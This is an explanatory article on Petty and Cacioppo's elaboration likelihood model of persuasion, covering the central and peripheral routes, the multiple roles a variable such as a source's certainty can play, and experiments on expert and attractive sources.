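# How one variable can play several roles in the elaboration likelihood model of persuasion

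## How the elaboration likelihood model explains persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model is a social psychology theory of how messages change people's attitudes. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo began work on it in the late 1970s and presented it as seven postulates in their book chapter *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They use "attitude" to mean a person's overall evaluation of a person, object, issue or proposal. Persuasion is any change in that evaluation that comes from exposure to a message. A voter may come to like a political candidate because her positions impress him, or because pleasant music plays behind her commercial. Petty and Cacioppo count both as persuasion, but they hold that the two changes happen through different processes and produce attitudes of different strength. In their model, which process occurs depends largely on how much the voter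 thinks about what he hears.

### The conflicting findings on expertise

Petty and Cacioppo built the model to make sense of conflicting research on persuasion. They believed psychologists had gathered perhaps more data and theory on attitude change than on any other topic in the social sciences, yet agreed on very little. In a 1977 survey of the field, Muzafer Sherif described a "reigning confusion". Nearly every variable researchers had studied increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others, and reduced it in still others.

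Petty and Cacioppo's example was the expertise of the source, the person or body a message comes from. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* and common sense both suggest that experts persuade more than non-experts. Kelman and Hovland (1953) also found that listeners moved further towards a message about the treatment of juvenile delinquents when it came from a source they had reason to respect. Petty and Cacioppo cite Rhine and Severance (1970) as a study in which expertise had no effect, and Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) as one in which the better source persuaded less. Someone who read all three studies would not have learned when to expect each result or what process produced it.

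### How much people think

The first postulate is that people want to hold correct attitudes. Correctness here is relative, since people judge their attitudes against a standard, often the opinions of others, that varies with the person and the situation. The postulate helps explain why people rely on experts. Someone who accepts an economist's verdict without following the economics is still trying to be right, but with less effort.

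According to the second postulate, the amount and kind of thinking that people are willing or able to do to reach a correct attitude varies. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys, reworks his own return under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. Another favours the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or opposes it because he opposes any tax increase. Nobody has time to study every message as carefully as the first citizen does, and Petty and Cacioppo assume that people spend more effort where being right matters more to them.

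The first citizen is doing what the model calls elaboration, which means thinking carefully about the information that bears on the merits of a message's proposal. A reader who elaborates compares each argument with what she already knows, draws inferences from it and forms her own view. Her own thoughts persuade her more than the sentences she has read. Petty and Cacioppo took this emphasis from the older cognitive response theory. According to *Psychological processes underlying persuasion*, researchers developed that theory because many studies had found that how much people learned from a message was a poor guide to how far it changed their minds.

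People who put in more mental effort usually elaborate more, but not always. Suppose two groups read the same text on a matter that concerns them, but an experimenter has made one group's copy harder to read by scattering labels through it. That group probably works harder but may elaborate less, because the labels interfere with weighing the arguments.

Elaboration runs along a continuum, from no thought about the message to scrutiny of every argument and full integration of the results into the person's existing beliefs. How much a person elaborates depends on both motivation and ability. The experiments below most often use personal relevance as the motivational variable. Petty adds accountability (having to answer for one's judgement) and need for cognition (a lasting taste for effortful thinking) in the lecture slides *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Distraction reduces ability, while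 repetition of the message and knowledge of the topic increase it.

Knowledge matters because people who know little about a topic have little to test an argument against, though they can still fall back on rules of thumb. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe one such rule. People who have found that strong messages are usually long and detailed may come to treat length itself as a sign of strength. To notice that a long message is full of bad arguments, they would have to read it with some care.

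Between the two ends of the continuum, people give a message some thought but not their full attention. They weigh the first few arguments and skip the rest, or go through all of them without much attention. Petty also places in this middle range readers who have not yet decided whether a message deserves any effort, and who are therefore easy to push towards more or less thinking.

### The central and peripheral routes

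Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion near the top of the continuum the central route and persuasion near the bottom the peripheral route. Their flow chart goes roughly as follows. A person who receives a message thinks about it if she is motivated and able to. Her thoughts may be mostly favourable, mostly unfavourable, or neither. If one kind predominates, her attitude changes by the central route, for or against the proposal, provided that she also stores new thoughts in memory or different thoughts become more prominent than before.

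Any of these steps can fail. The reader may not care, she may not follow the arguments, her favorable and unfavorable thoughts may balance out, or she may not retain any new thoughts. Her attitude may still shift by the peripheral route if the situation contains a peripheral cue, a feature that changes attitudes without the reader weighing the arguments. Examples include an attractive speaker, a good mood or a long list of points. Without a cue, she keeps her original attitude.

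Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, relates each question to what she remembers of the subject, and picks the answer that seems true. She may still get it wrong, just as the central route doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The other student doesn't know the material or doesn't care, so he reasons about exams instead, for example that "a" is seldom right or that "c" has come up twice already. He may be thinking quite hard, but he is on the peripheral route because none of his thinking concerns the subject of the question. Similarly, a listener who reasons that a speaker must be honest because she is arguing against her own interests has made a fairly sophisticated inference without examining any of her arguments.

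The seventh postulate explains why the distinction matters outside the laboratory. Petty and Cacioppo claim that attitude changes based mostly on thinking about arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later counter-messages better than changes based mostly on cues. They attribute this to how each route affects memory. A person who weighs eight arguments returns to her beliefs about the topic eight times, whereas a cue may require her to do so only once. Each return strengthens the links among those beliefs, so the attitude later comes to mind easily, along with the reasons for it. She may also be aware that she thought hard and trust her conclusion more as a result.

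This claim assumes that both people have heard the same message and changed by the same amount. Repetition can close some of the gap, which is one reason advertisers who rely on cues have to keep repeating them.

The older experiments on sources fit the postulate fairly well. In Kelman and Hovland's study and several others of the period, people who heard the respected source lost much of their initial change over time. These experiments did not vary how much listeners thought, though, so they did not test the postulate. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) came closer to testing it. They measured beliefs at the outset, after a first message, and after a second, opposing message, and the new beliefs of people high in need for cognition resisted the second message better. But the experimenters did not assign people to think more or less. Need for cognition is a trait, and people with more of it may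 differ in other ways that help them hold on to a belief.

### Strong and weak messages

Experimenters testing the model need a way to tell whether people are scrutinising a message. Asking them is unreliable, so experimenters usually write two versions of the message, one with strong arguments and one with weak arguments. Readers who think carefully should notice the strengths of the first and the flaws in the second, so the first should persuade them much more. Readers who hardly think should respond to both in much the same way. The difference in attitudes between the two versions therefore indicates how much readers are elaborating, and most experiments in this literature depend on this measure.

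Varying the number of arguments in a message is simpler than varying their quality, but it doesn't show whether people thought carefully about them. Shelly Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments, and the six-argument message had more effect on those with a stake in the issue. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) objected that a listener can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them. Chaiken's result may therefore have come from careful thought or from the rule that more is better. They instead gave everyone eight arguments and varied the quality.

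The researchers first collect a large pool of arguments for a proposal, then pretest them on people who will not take part in the main experiment, recording the thoughts each argument provokes. They put arguments that draw mostly favourable thoughts into the strong message and those that draw mostly counterarguments into the weak one.

The messages in the 1981 experiment argued that seniors at the University of Missouri should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in standardised achievement scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had to take a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The two messages were equally long, and pretest readers found them equally easy to follow. If the weak message had also been confusing, it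 would have reduced people's ability to think about it, making argument quality a less reliable measure of how much they were thinking. The students in the main experiment rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 on an 11-point scale and of the weak ones at 4.5.

In this literature, a "strong" argument is one that provokes favourable thoughts in people who are paying attention, whether or not it is logically valid. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, criticised this definition for conflating an argument's strength with its valence.

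Argument strength therefore depends on the audience. Snyder and DeBono (1985) showed people advertisements for products such as a mint-flavoured coffee. Some sold an image, with a couple smiling over their cups by candlelight, and others described the flavours. People who care a lot about the impression they make would pay more for products with image advertisements, and people who care little about it would pay more when the advertisements described the products' attributes. Petty and Cacioppo accept Snyder and DeBono's view that both groups were on the central route. Each group judged the product by what it saw as the product's merits, which for the first group included the image. Comprehensive exams are a convenient topic for laboratory studies partly because most students judge them on much the same grounds.

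### The trade-off between cues and scrutiny

Petty and Cacioppo's sixth postulate is that peripheral cues become relatively more important in persuasion as motivation or ability to process arguments falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny rises. Neither cues nor arguments have to lose all their influence. A lack of either motivation or ability is enough to shift the balance toward cues. A reader who cares a great deal about a technical question but cannot follow it may rely on the author's credentials, and so may a reader who could follow it but doesn't care enough to try. If the first reader later gains the knowledge, or the second finds a reason to care, either may return to the arguments and change their attitude by the central route.

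Chaiken's experiment shows the pattern, though there is doubt about what her count of arguments measured. The number of arguments, but not the speaker's likability, changed the opinions of people with a high stake in the issue. The reverse was true for people with a low stake. In a second experiment, low-stake listeners changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one, while high-stake listeners leaned slightly the other way.

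Petty and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the quality of the arguments instead of the number. They told half of their students that the exam might be introduced the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might be introduced in ten years. The first group relied mainly on the quality of the arguments and the second mainly on the expertise of the source. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann applied the design to magazine advertising, with famous athletes or ordinary citizens as endorsers. The endorser had less influence on readers who were more involved with the product, and the arguments had more.

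In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested when people weigh arguments and when they count them. Students read a case for raising tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant one, that contained three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. The six should be more persuasive than the three strong ones only to readers who count, because the added arguments are weak. Petty reports that students judged the arguments on their merits when their own fees were at stake and counted them when the fees were someone else's. The same text could therefore persuade through the quality of its arguments or through their number, depending on whether the issue affected the reader.

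The trade-off explains much of the early confusion over expertise. If researchers ignored how much their audiences cared, some would have found that experts persuade and others that they make no difference, depending on the audience. Rhine and Severance's study, the standard example of no effect, supports this reading. Petty and colleagues described it in 1981 as showing that credibility mattered more to people with little involvement, so expertise apparently influenced some of the audience and had little or no effect on the rest.

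Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt's result is harder to explain. If expertise were only a favourable cue, more scrutiny could eliminate its benefit but could not make an expert less persuasive than a non-expert. Expertise must therefore also act in some other way. Under Petty and Cacioppo's third postulate, a single variable may serve as an argument, as a cue, or as an influence on how much people think and in which direction.

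## The roles one variable can play, and the pattern each predicts

The last role that the third postulate of *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* lists for a variable is affecting "the extent or direction of issue and argument elaboration". Extent and direction differ, since a reader can think a great deal about a message but do so one-sidedly. Petty and Cacioppo therefore give each its own postulate.

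Their fourth postulate concerns the extent of thinking. A variable that affects people's motivation or ability to process a message relatively objectively does so by increasing or reducing their scrutiny of the arguments. The fifth postulate concerns the direction of thinking. A variable that makes processing relatively biased tilts people's thoughts towards the favourable or the unfavourable side, again by acting on motivation, ability or both. Counting extent and direction separately gives four roles: argument, cue, influence on the amount of thinking, and bias. Researchers call these a variable's "multiple roles", and they call the third postulate the multiple-roles postulate for short. In *Psychological processes underlying persuasion*, Petty and Briñol list the same four and add a fifth, an effect on how much people trust the thoughts they already have.

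The postulate applies to any feature of the source, the message, the audience or the surroundings. Petty illustrates it with mood. Someone deciding whether to marry might reasonably count the happiness she feels around her partner as evidence. A man who thinks hard about an advertisement while in a good mood may judge the product's benefits more likely than he would if he were sad. A woman who barely attends to the same advertisement may decide she likes the product simply because she feels good. Sadness can also make people think harder, because it signals a problem that needs solving.

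The rest of this section uses one variable as its example, how sure a source sounds. Suppose students read a writer's case for comprehensive exams. In one version she states her points without reservation, and in the other she hedges them with "perhaps" and "I think". Her arguments are the same in both.

### Certainty as a peripheral cue

Some cues attach a feeling to the proposal. Petty and Cacioppo mention experiments that changed attitudes with pleasant things such as food or unpleasant ones such as electric shocks. Other cues prompt a simple rule or inference, and the writer's certainty would probably work this way. A student who is barely reading decides that the writer must be right because she seems certain.

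The inference depends on what the reader takes the sign to mean. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) point out in their review of research on the voice, *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence and Evaluative Judgments*, that listeners tend to hear a low-pitched speaker as confident, but probably won't if they believe he has a sore throat. Similarly, a student who knows that the writer is certain about everything may infer nothing from her certainty about exams.

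If the writer's certainty acts as a cue, it should have a larger effect on students the experimenter has distracted than on attentive ones, because cues matter most at the low end of the elaboration continuum. An equal or larger effect on the attentive students would count against the cue explanation. So would evidence that the writer's certainty changed students' attitudes by changing what they thought about the exams, since a cue does not need to work through such thoughts.

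### Certainty as an argument

Petty and Cacioppo call any information in a message an "argument" if it helps a particular person judge the proposal on the dimensions that matter to her. According to Petty, someone thinking carefully asks whether the information is relevant and valid, whether it points to consequences she would welcome, and how likely those consequences are.

The writer's certainty about comprehensive exams is not an argument for them, because it is irrelevant to whether they are a good policy. Guyer and colleagues use an advertisement for a public speaking course to show when certainty can be an argument. If the speaker in the advertisement sounds sure of herself, listeners may reason that the course taught her to speak that way, and if she sounds hesitant, they may take that as evidence that the course does not work. The same delivery would be irrelevant to the merits of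 a photography course.

Relevance is harder to settle for questions of fact. A patient who asks a doctor whether a rash is contagious can't inspect many arguments herself, so she may sensibly treat the doctor's certainty as part of the evidence if he is usually right when he is sure. Petty and Cacioppo's definition allows for this because it depends on what the individual sees as bearing on the merits. An experimenter therefore can't assume that certainty is irrelevant just because it belongs to the source.

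Listeners can treat a speaker's confidence as an argument only if they notice how it bears on the merits of the course, so this role belongs at the high end of the elaboration continuum. Researchers can test for it by keeping the speaker's manner the same and changing the topic. If a confident speaker helps the photography course as much as the public speaking course, listeners are not using her confidence as an argument. An effect that appeared only in inattentive listeners would also point to some other role.

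### Certainty as an influence on the amount of thinking

Processing is relatively objective, in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, when a person tries to find the truth, whatever it turns out to be, and has the knowledge and opportunity to consider the arguments impartially. Their example is a couple looking for their first mortgage who want the best loan and do not mind which bank provides it.

More scrutiny of this kind widens the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak messages. Distraction reduces this scrutiny, so it can make a weak message more persuasive and a strong one less so.

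The writer's certainty should affect how closely students read mainly in the middle of the elaboration continuum, where it may lead them to read either more closely or less. A student who already intends to check every line has little room to check more, and one reading next to a loud party cannot check much, however interested she is.

If the writer's certainty affects how much students think, it should change the gap between their attitudes after the strong message and after the weak one. If the gap is the same for the sure writer and the unsure one, certainty has not altered the amount of thinking, however much the average attitude has moved. The explanation is also doubtful if the gap changes just as much among students whose attention the experimenter has already fixed at a high or low level.

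### Certainty as a bias on thinking

Unlike the couple with the mortgage, parents who ask themselves whether their child is a delinquent face a threatening answer. They may think about the evidence for hours and find an excuse for every piece of it. Petty and Cacioppo call this a motivational bias. Ability can also bias thinking, even when a person doesn't wish for a particular answer. Someone who knows many facts on one side of a question and few on the other will find it easier to defend the side they know.

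Petty and Cacioppo liken objective processing to bottom-up processing in cognitive psychology, in which incoming information guides the conclusion. They liken biased processing to top-down processing, in which existing beliefs guide how people interpret the information. Petty and Cacioppo call processing only "relatively" objective or biased because pure cases are probably rare. Most people have mixed motives and know somewhat more about one side of an issue.

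Bias can also enter after someone reads a message. A reader may skim it because the issue does not affect him, then find a month later that it does. He then has to think with whatever arguments he remembers. If he remembers the good arguments for his own side and the bad ones for the other, his thinking will be biased even if he thinks hard.

In the exam experiment, a student might read that universities with comprehensive exams send more graduates to good jobs. The exams may have caused this, or such universities may attract better students. If the writer sounds sure, the student may think of ways exams could help graduates. If the writer hedges, the student may think first of the alternative explanation. Guyer and colleagues expect this kind of bias among people who are thinking carefully, especially when the information can be interpreted in several ways.

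If a variable biases thinking, the reader's thoughts should become more favourable and attitudes should follow them. Bias cannot explain a difference in attitudes if the sure writer's readers think no more favourably about the message than the unsure writer's readers do. It also cannot easily explain an effect that is just as large among students who gave the message almost no thought. The biasing effect should shrink when clear-cut arguments replace ambiguous ones.

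### Self-validation

In the four roles above, certainty either bypasses the reader's thoughts or affects which thoughts she has. Petty, Briñol and Tormala proposed the self-validation hypothesis in 2002 to address a different question, whether people use the thoughts they have. Two students may both think that an exam would make them study harder, but the thought should have more effect on the attitude of the one who is more confident in it.

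Confidence in a thought is different from how likely or desirable its content seems. In Petty's example, one person thinks terriers are loyal, rates loyalty at +2 for desirability, and puts the chance that the dog is loyal at 0.8. A standard calculation multiplies the two to give 1.6 in the terrier's favour. Another person also thinks terriers are loyal but is vaguer about both ratings, placing desirability between +1 and +3 and likelihood between 0.5 and 0.9. Both would write "loyal" when listing their thoughts about terriers, but the vaguer person should rely on that thought less.

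Confidence in favourable thoughts should increase persuasion, and confidence in unfavourable thoughts should reduce it. Briñol and Petty (2003) tested this by having students at Ohio State University nod or shake their heads once a second while they listened to a message about comprehensive exams. The students believed they were testing headphones and were told to pay close attention. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less persuasive, apparently by making students more confident in their thoughts, including their objections.

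Briñol and Petty also asked the students how confident they were in their thoughts. When they accounted for the answers, the link between head movements and attitudes fell from 0.40 to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. However, the students moved their heads while forming their thoughts, so the movements could also have affected the thoughts themselves, and the evidence for self-validation comes largely from the confidence ratings.

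Another of their experiments had less of this problem. Students wrote down three positive or three negative traits of their own that mattered for getting a job, using either their dominant hand or their other hand, which produced shaky writing. Traits written with the dominant hand had more influence on students' self-esteem, and confidence in the traits again accounted for the effect. Since the experimenters had fixed the number and direction of the thoughts, neither extra scrutiny nor bias is a likely explanation. But nobody was trying to persuade these students, so the experiment is less direct evidence about messages.

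A sure source could have a similar effect on readers. Guyer and colleagues suggest that people may misattribute confidence that comes from elsewhere to whatever thought is in their minds, even an unrelated one. A student who has just found a flaw in an argument could then become surer of the flaw because the writer sounds sure of the argument. This role requires a reader who has thoughts to validate, so it belongs at the high end of the elaboration continuum. This explanation would be wrong if readers of the sure and unsure writers were equally confident in their thoughts, or if the thoughts themselves differed and that difference accounted for the readers' attitudes.

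### An invented experiment

Suppose the students rate comprehensive exams on a nine-point scale, where 9 is the most favourable. Half read strong arguments and half read weak ones. When the writer is unsure, the average rating is 6 after strong arguments and 4 after weak ones. The table gives invented averages for the sure writer under each role.

| Role of the writer's certainty | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
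|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (same as the unsure writer) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Peripheral cue | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Increases scrutiny | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Reduces scrutiny | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Favourable bias | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Self-validation | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Argument, where certainty bears on the merits | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Argument, where it does not | 6 | 4 | 2 |

As a cue, certainty adds a point to both messages' scores, because a student who relies on it pays little attention to the quality of the arguments. More scrutiny raises the strong message's score and lowers the weak one's by the same amount, so the average stays at 5. Less scrutiny narrows the gap between the scores and also leaves the average at 5.

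These figures show how a researcher could go wrong by using only one message. With strong arguments alone, the sure writer does better by one point whether certainty acts as a cue, a bias or a relevant argument, or works through self-validation or added scrutiny. The researcher would learn that certainty persuades but almost nothing about why. With weak arguments alone, the sure writer may do better or worse than the unsure one. A researcher who mixed the two kinds of argument might find no effect, even if certainty had doubled the gap between them. Sherif's "reigning confusion" consisted of such increases, decreases and null results. Reduced scrutiny is one way a source that seems better could end up less persuasive.

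Even with both messages, the averages do not identify the role, because a cue and a favourable bias both produce 7 and 5, and added scrutiny and self-validation both produce 7 and 3. Thought listing can help distinguish the two roles in each pair. Students write down the thoughts they had about the message, and then they or independent judges mark each one as favourable, unfavourable, neutral or irrelevant.

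Suppose each student lists six thoughts, and readers of the strong message from the unsure writer list four favourable and two unfavourable. If certainty is a cue, readers of the same message from the sure writer should list about the same numbers of each, although their attitudes are a point higher. If certainty biases their thinking, they might list five favourable thoughts and one unfavourable. The weak message should show the same bias, so readers might list three of each when the writer is sure, compared with two favourable and four unfavourable when the writer is unsure.

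Added scrutiny would change the weak message's list in the opposite direction, to one favourable and five unfavourable, because students who read more closely find more flaws. With self-validation, the lists would stay the same for both messages, but students' reported confidence in each thought should change, so the experimenter has to ask about that too.

In principle, thought listing can also help separate a bias from a relevant argument. If certainty is an argument for the public speaking course, some listeners should list it among their reasons, for example by writing that the course had clearly worked for the speaker. If it is a bias, their thoughts about the course's other features should become more favourable. Changing the topic is still the stronger test, because listeners may use a reason without writing it down.

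Students write thought lists after the message, and often after giving their attitudes, so some may look for thoughts that justify an opinion they reached in another way. If they do, a cue will look like a bias. The experimenter also assigns students to a sure or an unsure writer but not to particular thoughts, so the link between thoughts and attitudes is only a correlation. Experimenters therefore need other ways to tell the roles apart.

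One option is to vary when students learn how sure the writer is. If they learn this only after they have read the message and formed their thoughts, her certainty cannot have changed how carefully they read or how they interpreted the arguments. A 7 and 3 pattern in this condition would favour self-validation over scrutiny. A 7 and 5 pattern would favour a cue over a bias, though a relevant argument could still produce it. Petty and Briñol treat the order of events as one of the main conditions that decide which process occurs. But a writer's certainty usually runs through the whole text, so to present it afterwards the experimenter has to move the hedges and assurances to a separate note, which makes the situation less natural.

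Experimenters can also set the level of elaboration. The two-point gap for the unsure writer implies that readers are giving the message some thought. Among heavily distracted students, the gap should almost close, with perhaps 5 for both messages, and a cue would then raise both to 6. Among students who expect to take the exam next year, the unsure writer might already get 7.5 and 2.5, which leaves little room for certainty to increase scrutiny. An effect only at low elaboration suggests a cue, while an effect at high elaboration suggests a bias, an argument or self-validation, depending on the readers' thoughts.

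The full design therefore has two levels each of certainty, argument quality and elaboration, which makes eight groups of students even without varying the timing or the topic. Every additional comparison needs more participants, and a difference between two gaps is harder to detect than a difference between two averages. Few experiments include all of these variations, so most can rule out only some of the roles.

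The ends of the scale can also distort the pattern. If strong arguments from the unsure writer already average 8.5 on a nine-point scale, a certainty cue worth one point can add only half a point there, but it can add a full point to the weak message. The gap between strong and weak arguments then shrinks, and certainty appears to have reduced scrutiny when it hasn't. Pretesting the messages so that the averages start near the middle of the scale makes this less likely.

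Guyer and colleagues note that people who suspect a speaker's manner has swayed them, and don't want it to sway them, may adjust their judgement in the other direction. If they adjust too far, the unsure speaker becomes more persuasive. In the invented experiment, this might give the sure writer averages of 5 and 3, which look like the effect of a negative cue, such as an unlikable writer. But correction takes effort, so Guyer and colleagues expect it mainly from people who are thinking hard, whereas a cue should affect people who are not.

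### Features of the source are not always cues

In his slides, Petty names studies of source credibility or attractiveness for each of the five roles. Introductory accounts of the model, however, tend to treat anything about the source as a peripheral cue. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a page on a teaching website, gives a speaker's looks and apparent expertise as common examples. Petty and Cacioppo's flow chart gives this reading some support, since it lists attractive and expert sources as peripheral cues, next to the number of arguments. But their third postulate, on the following page of the chapter, does not restrict source features to that role, and the chart is best read as a list of things that can serve as cues when people are not thinking much.

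Petty and Cacioppo's example of an advertisement for an invented cigarette brand, Calboro, shows why the distinction between message and source does not match the distinction between argument and cue. The advertisement has a photograph of a man and a woman riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. Smokers over fifty who worry about their health may study the list for facts about tar, so for them its contents are arguments. Teenage smokers who want to impress their friends care about the brand's rugged image, so for them the photograph supplies the argument. Non-smokers over fifty have little interest in cigarettes, but the scenery may act as a cue that makes them like the brand for a moment. For teenage non-smokers, the cue may be the number of reasons, which may briefly impress them.

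The photograph and the list therefore each serve as an argument for one audience and a cue for another. If an experimenter varies a source's expertise and attitudes change, that result does not by itself show that the peripheral route was at work. The same is true of certainty. For either variable, the experimenter also needs evidence of how readers processed the message.

### What the postulates leave open

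Knowing where readers are on the elaboration continuum narrows down the roles a variable is likely to play, but it does not give the direction of the effect. Petty and Cacioppo's fourth postulate is that variables can either increase or reduce scrutiny, but it includes no rule for predicting which a given variable will do. For some variables, such as distraction and personal relevance, the direction is easy to guess.

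The writer's certainty could plausibly make people think more or less carefully about a message. Guyer and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure whether to make an effort may listen more closely to a confident speaker because she seems to know what she is talking about. One could equally argue that they will listen less closely because she seems to have settled the matter already. Fast speech makes a speaker sound surer, but very fast speech is hard to follow and so reduces the listener's ability to weigh what she says.

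The model also leaves the direction of bias open, because Petty and Cacioppo's fifth postulate allows for both favourable and unfavourable bias. Certainty in a message may lead a careful reader to interpret ambiguous evidence favourably, or it may seem arrogant to her and lead her to look for mistakes.

The postulates do not predict whether a writer's certainty will increase or reduce scrutiny, so a researcher also needs a theory of what readers infer from certainty. She could pretest this theory, as she does the arguments, by asking a separate group of students whether a very sure writer makes them want to read more closely or feel that they can relax. If most of them want to read more closely, she can predict a wider gap between strong and weak arguments before she runs the main experiment, and a narrower gap would then count against her prediction. Without such a prediction, she can describe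 a wider gap as increased scrutiny and a narrower one as reduced scrutiny once the results are in. This is why critics complain that the multiple-roles postulate fits any result.

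## Experiments on expert and attractive sources

Many of the early experiments behind the multiple-roles postulate varied the source of a message, because an experimenter can change a name, job title or photograph without changing the message. Together, these experiments offer some support for all five roles, but most test only one or two, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

### Expertise as a cue

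The standard evidence for the cue role is a 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues on comprehensive exams. They told 145 undergraduates that the university's new chancellor had asked for several policy statements, which a campus radio station might broadcast, and that the psychology department was having the recordings rated for broadcast quality. This cover story gave the experimenters a pretext to ask for the students' own opinions of the exams. Each student heard one recording over headphones, always in the same man's voice. The experimenters told half the students that the text came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor of education, and the other half that a class at a local high school had prepared it.

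The experimenters also varied the quality of the arguments and whether the exam might start next year or in ten years, which made eight groups of about 18 students. The table gives each group's average attitude in standard deviations, where zero is close to the average for everyone. Another 18 students, who heard no message, averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might arrive, and the source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
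|---|---|---|
| Next year, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, attributing the message to the Commission instead of the high school class raised attitudes by only about 0.1 on average, while replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised them by about 1.1. Among students who would have left long before the exam was introduced, the same changes raised attitudes by about 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. The trade-off in the sixth postulate predicts this reversal, which would also be expected if expertise served as a cue for the students with nothing at stake.

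The evidence that relevance changed the effect of the arguments is stronger than the evidence that it changed the effect of the cue, the source's expertise. Petty and colleagues tested each with an F value, which compares a difference with the variation expected by chance. The value for expertise was 3.92, only just above the 3.91 or so required for significance at the usual 5 per cent level with a sample of this size. The value for the arguments was 6.05.

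Only two groups differed significantly from the students who heard no message, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam that might affect them. Among students the exam would not affect, the Commission seemed persuasive partly because those who heard the high school class's message agreed somewhat less, on average, than students who heard no message. Petty and colleagues speculated that these listeners were rejecting the source, whereas listeners who might be affected and heard weak arguments were rejecting the arguments. Neither drop was significant, and the experimenters questioned the no-message students about two years after the main experiment. Still, a source can lower agreement as well as raise it, so comparing two sources doesn't show which of them changed attitudes.

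The students also judged the speaker partly by what he said. On an 11-point scale, those who thought he spoke for the Commission rated his qualifications at 6.8, while those who thought he spoke for the high school class rated them at 5.7. Argument quality made a bigger difference, with ratings of 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Experimenters treat source and message as separate variables, but a listener who hears eight good arguments may conclude that whoever wrote them knows the subject, regardless of how the source was described.

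Petty and colleagues asked the students to write down the arguments they remembered, but not to list their thoughts. Students with a stake remembered no more arguments than students without one, and the number a student remembered was almost unrelated to whether she agreed with the proposal. The students with nothing at stake had apparently taken the arguments in and then made little use of them. This fits the cue explanation, but without thought lists the experiment can't fully rule out that the Commission's name biased those students' thoughts. The evidence against such a bias is indirect. Strong and weak arguments had similar effects on these students, so they were probably thinking too little for a bias to have much effect.

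Other experiments found the same trade-off with other sources and outside the laboratory. Chaiken had found it for likable speakers, and *Persuasive communication of risk information* (1991), a field experiment, found it for credibility. Credible sources were more persuasive to people at the low end of the elaboration continuum and made no difference to people at the high end. Hardly any of the change remained 14 months later. The slight persistence in the high-elaboration group came entirely from people with a high need for cognition, so the experiment supports the seventh postulate less than the postulate's wording would lead one to expect.

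Petty and colleagues thought their result might explain why older research had treated the source as so important. Experimenters had usually chosen topics that hardly mattered to their audiences, which is when cues have the most influence. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argue that persuasion has only one route, interpret the same pattern differently.

### Credibility, attractiveness and the amount of thinking

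The 1981 experiment showed no clear effect of expertise on how closely students listened. The gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments was slightly smaller for the Commission than for the high school class, whether or not students had a stake in the issue. But with about 18 students per group, a difference between two gaps would have to be around 0.9 standard deviations to be significant, and the actual differences were 0.2 and 0.4. The model would not predict much of an effect here anyway, because the experimenters made relevance either high or low, and expertise should affect how much people think mainly when relevance is moderate.

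Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether a source's credibility affects how much people think about a message in *Field Dependence and Attitude Change* (1983). Students read a proposal they disagreed with, supported by strong or weak arguments, from a source with high or low credibility. The experimenters also sorted the students by field dependence, which psychologists usually measure by how easily someone can find a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Field-independent students, who find the shape easily, distinguished strong arguments from weak ones regardless of the source. Field-dependent students did so mainly when the source was credible. For them, credibility made the strong message more persuasive and the weak one less persuasive, which is the pattern of added scrutiny in the table of invented results.

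The two groups of students represent two levels of elaboration. The experimenters assume that field-independent people think about a message anyway, so a credible source can't add much, while field-dependent people need a reason to start. This is plausible, but the evidence that the field-dependent students began in the middle of the continuum is largely that credibility made them think more. If credibility had raised their agreement with both messages equally, one could have said that they were at the low end and were using it as a cue. Nobody had independently measured how much these students would have thought with no source.

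Attractiveness can produce a similar pattern. Puckett, Petty and colleagues (1983), in *The relative impact of age and attractiveness stereotypes on persuasion*, gave college students essays with strong or weak arguments, attributed to authors who were young or old and socially attractive or unattractive. Attractive authors were more persuasive than unattractive ones when the arguments were strong, and less persuasive when the arguments were weak. The author's age made hardly any difference.

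The students' ratings of the essay depended only on the quality of its arguments, not on who had written it. This fits badly with the obvious explanation for the results, that an attractive author makes people read more carefully. If the students had read the attractive author's essay more closely, one would expect them to rate a strong essay higher and a weak one lower when it was hers. Their opinions on the issue did show this pattern.

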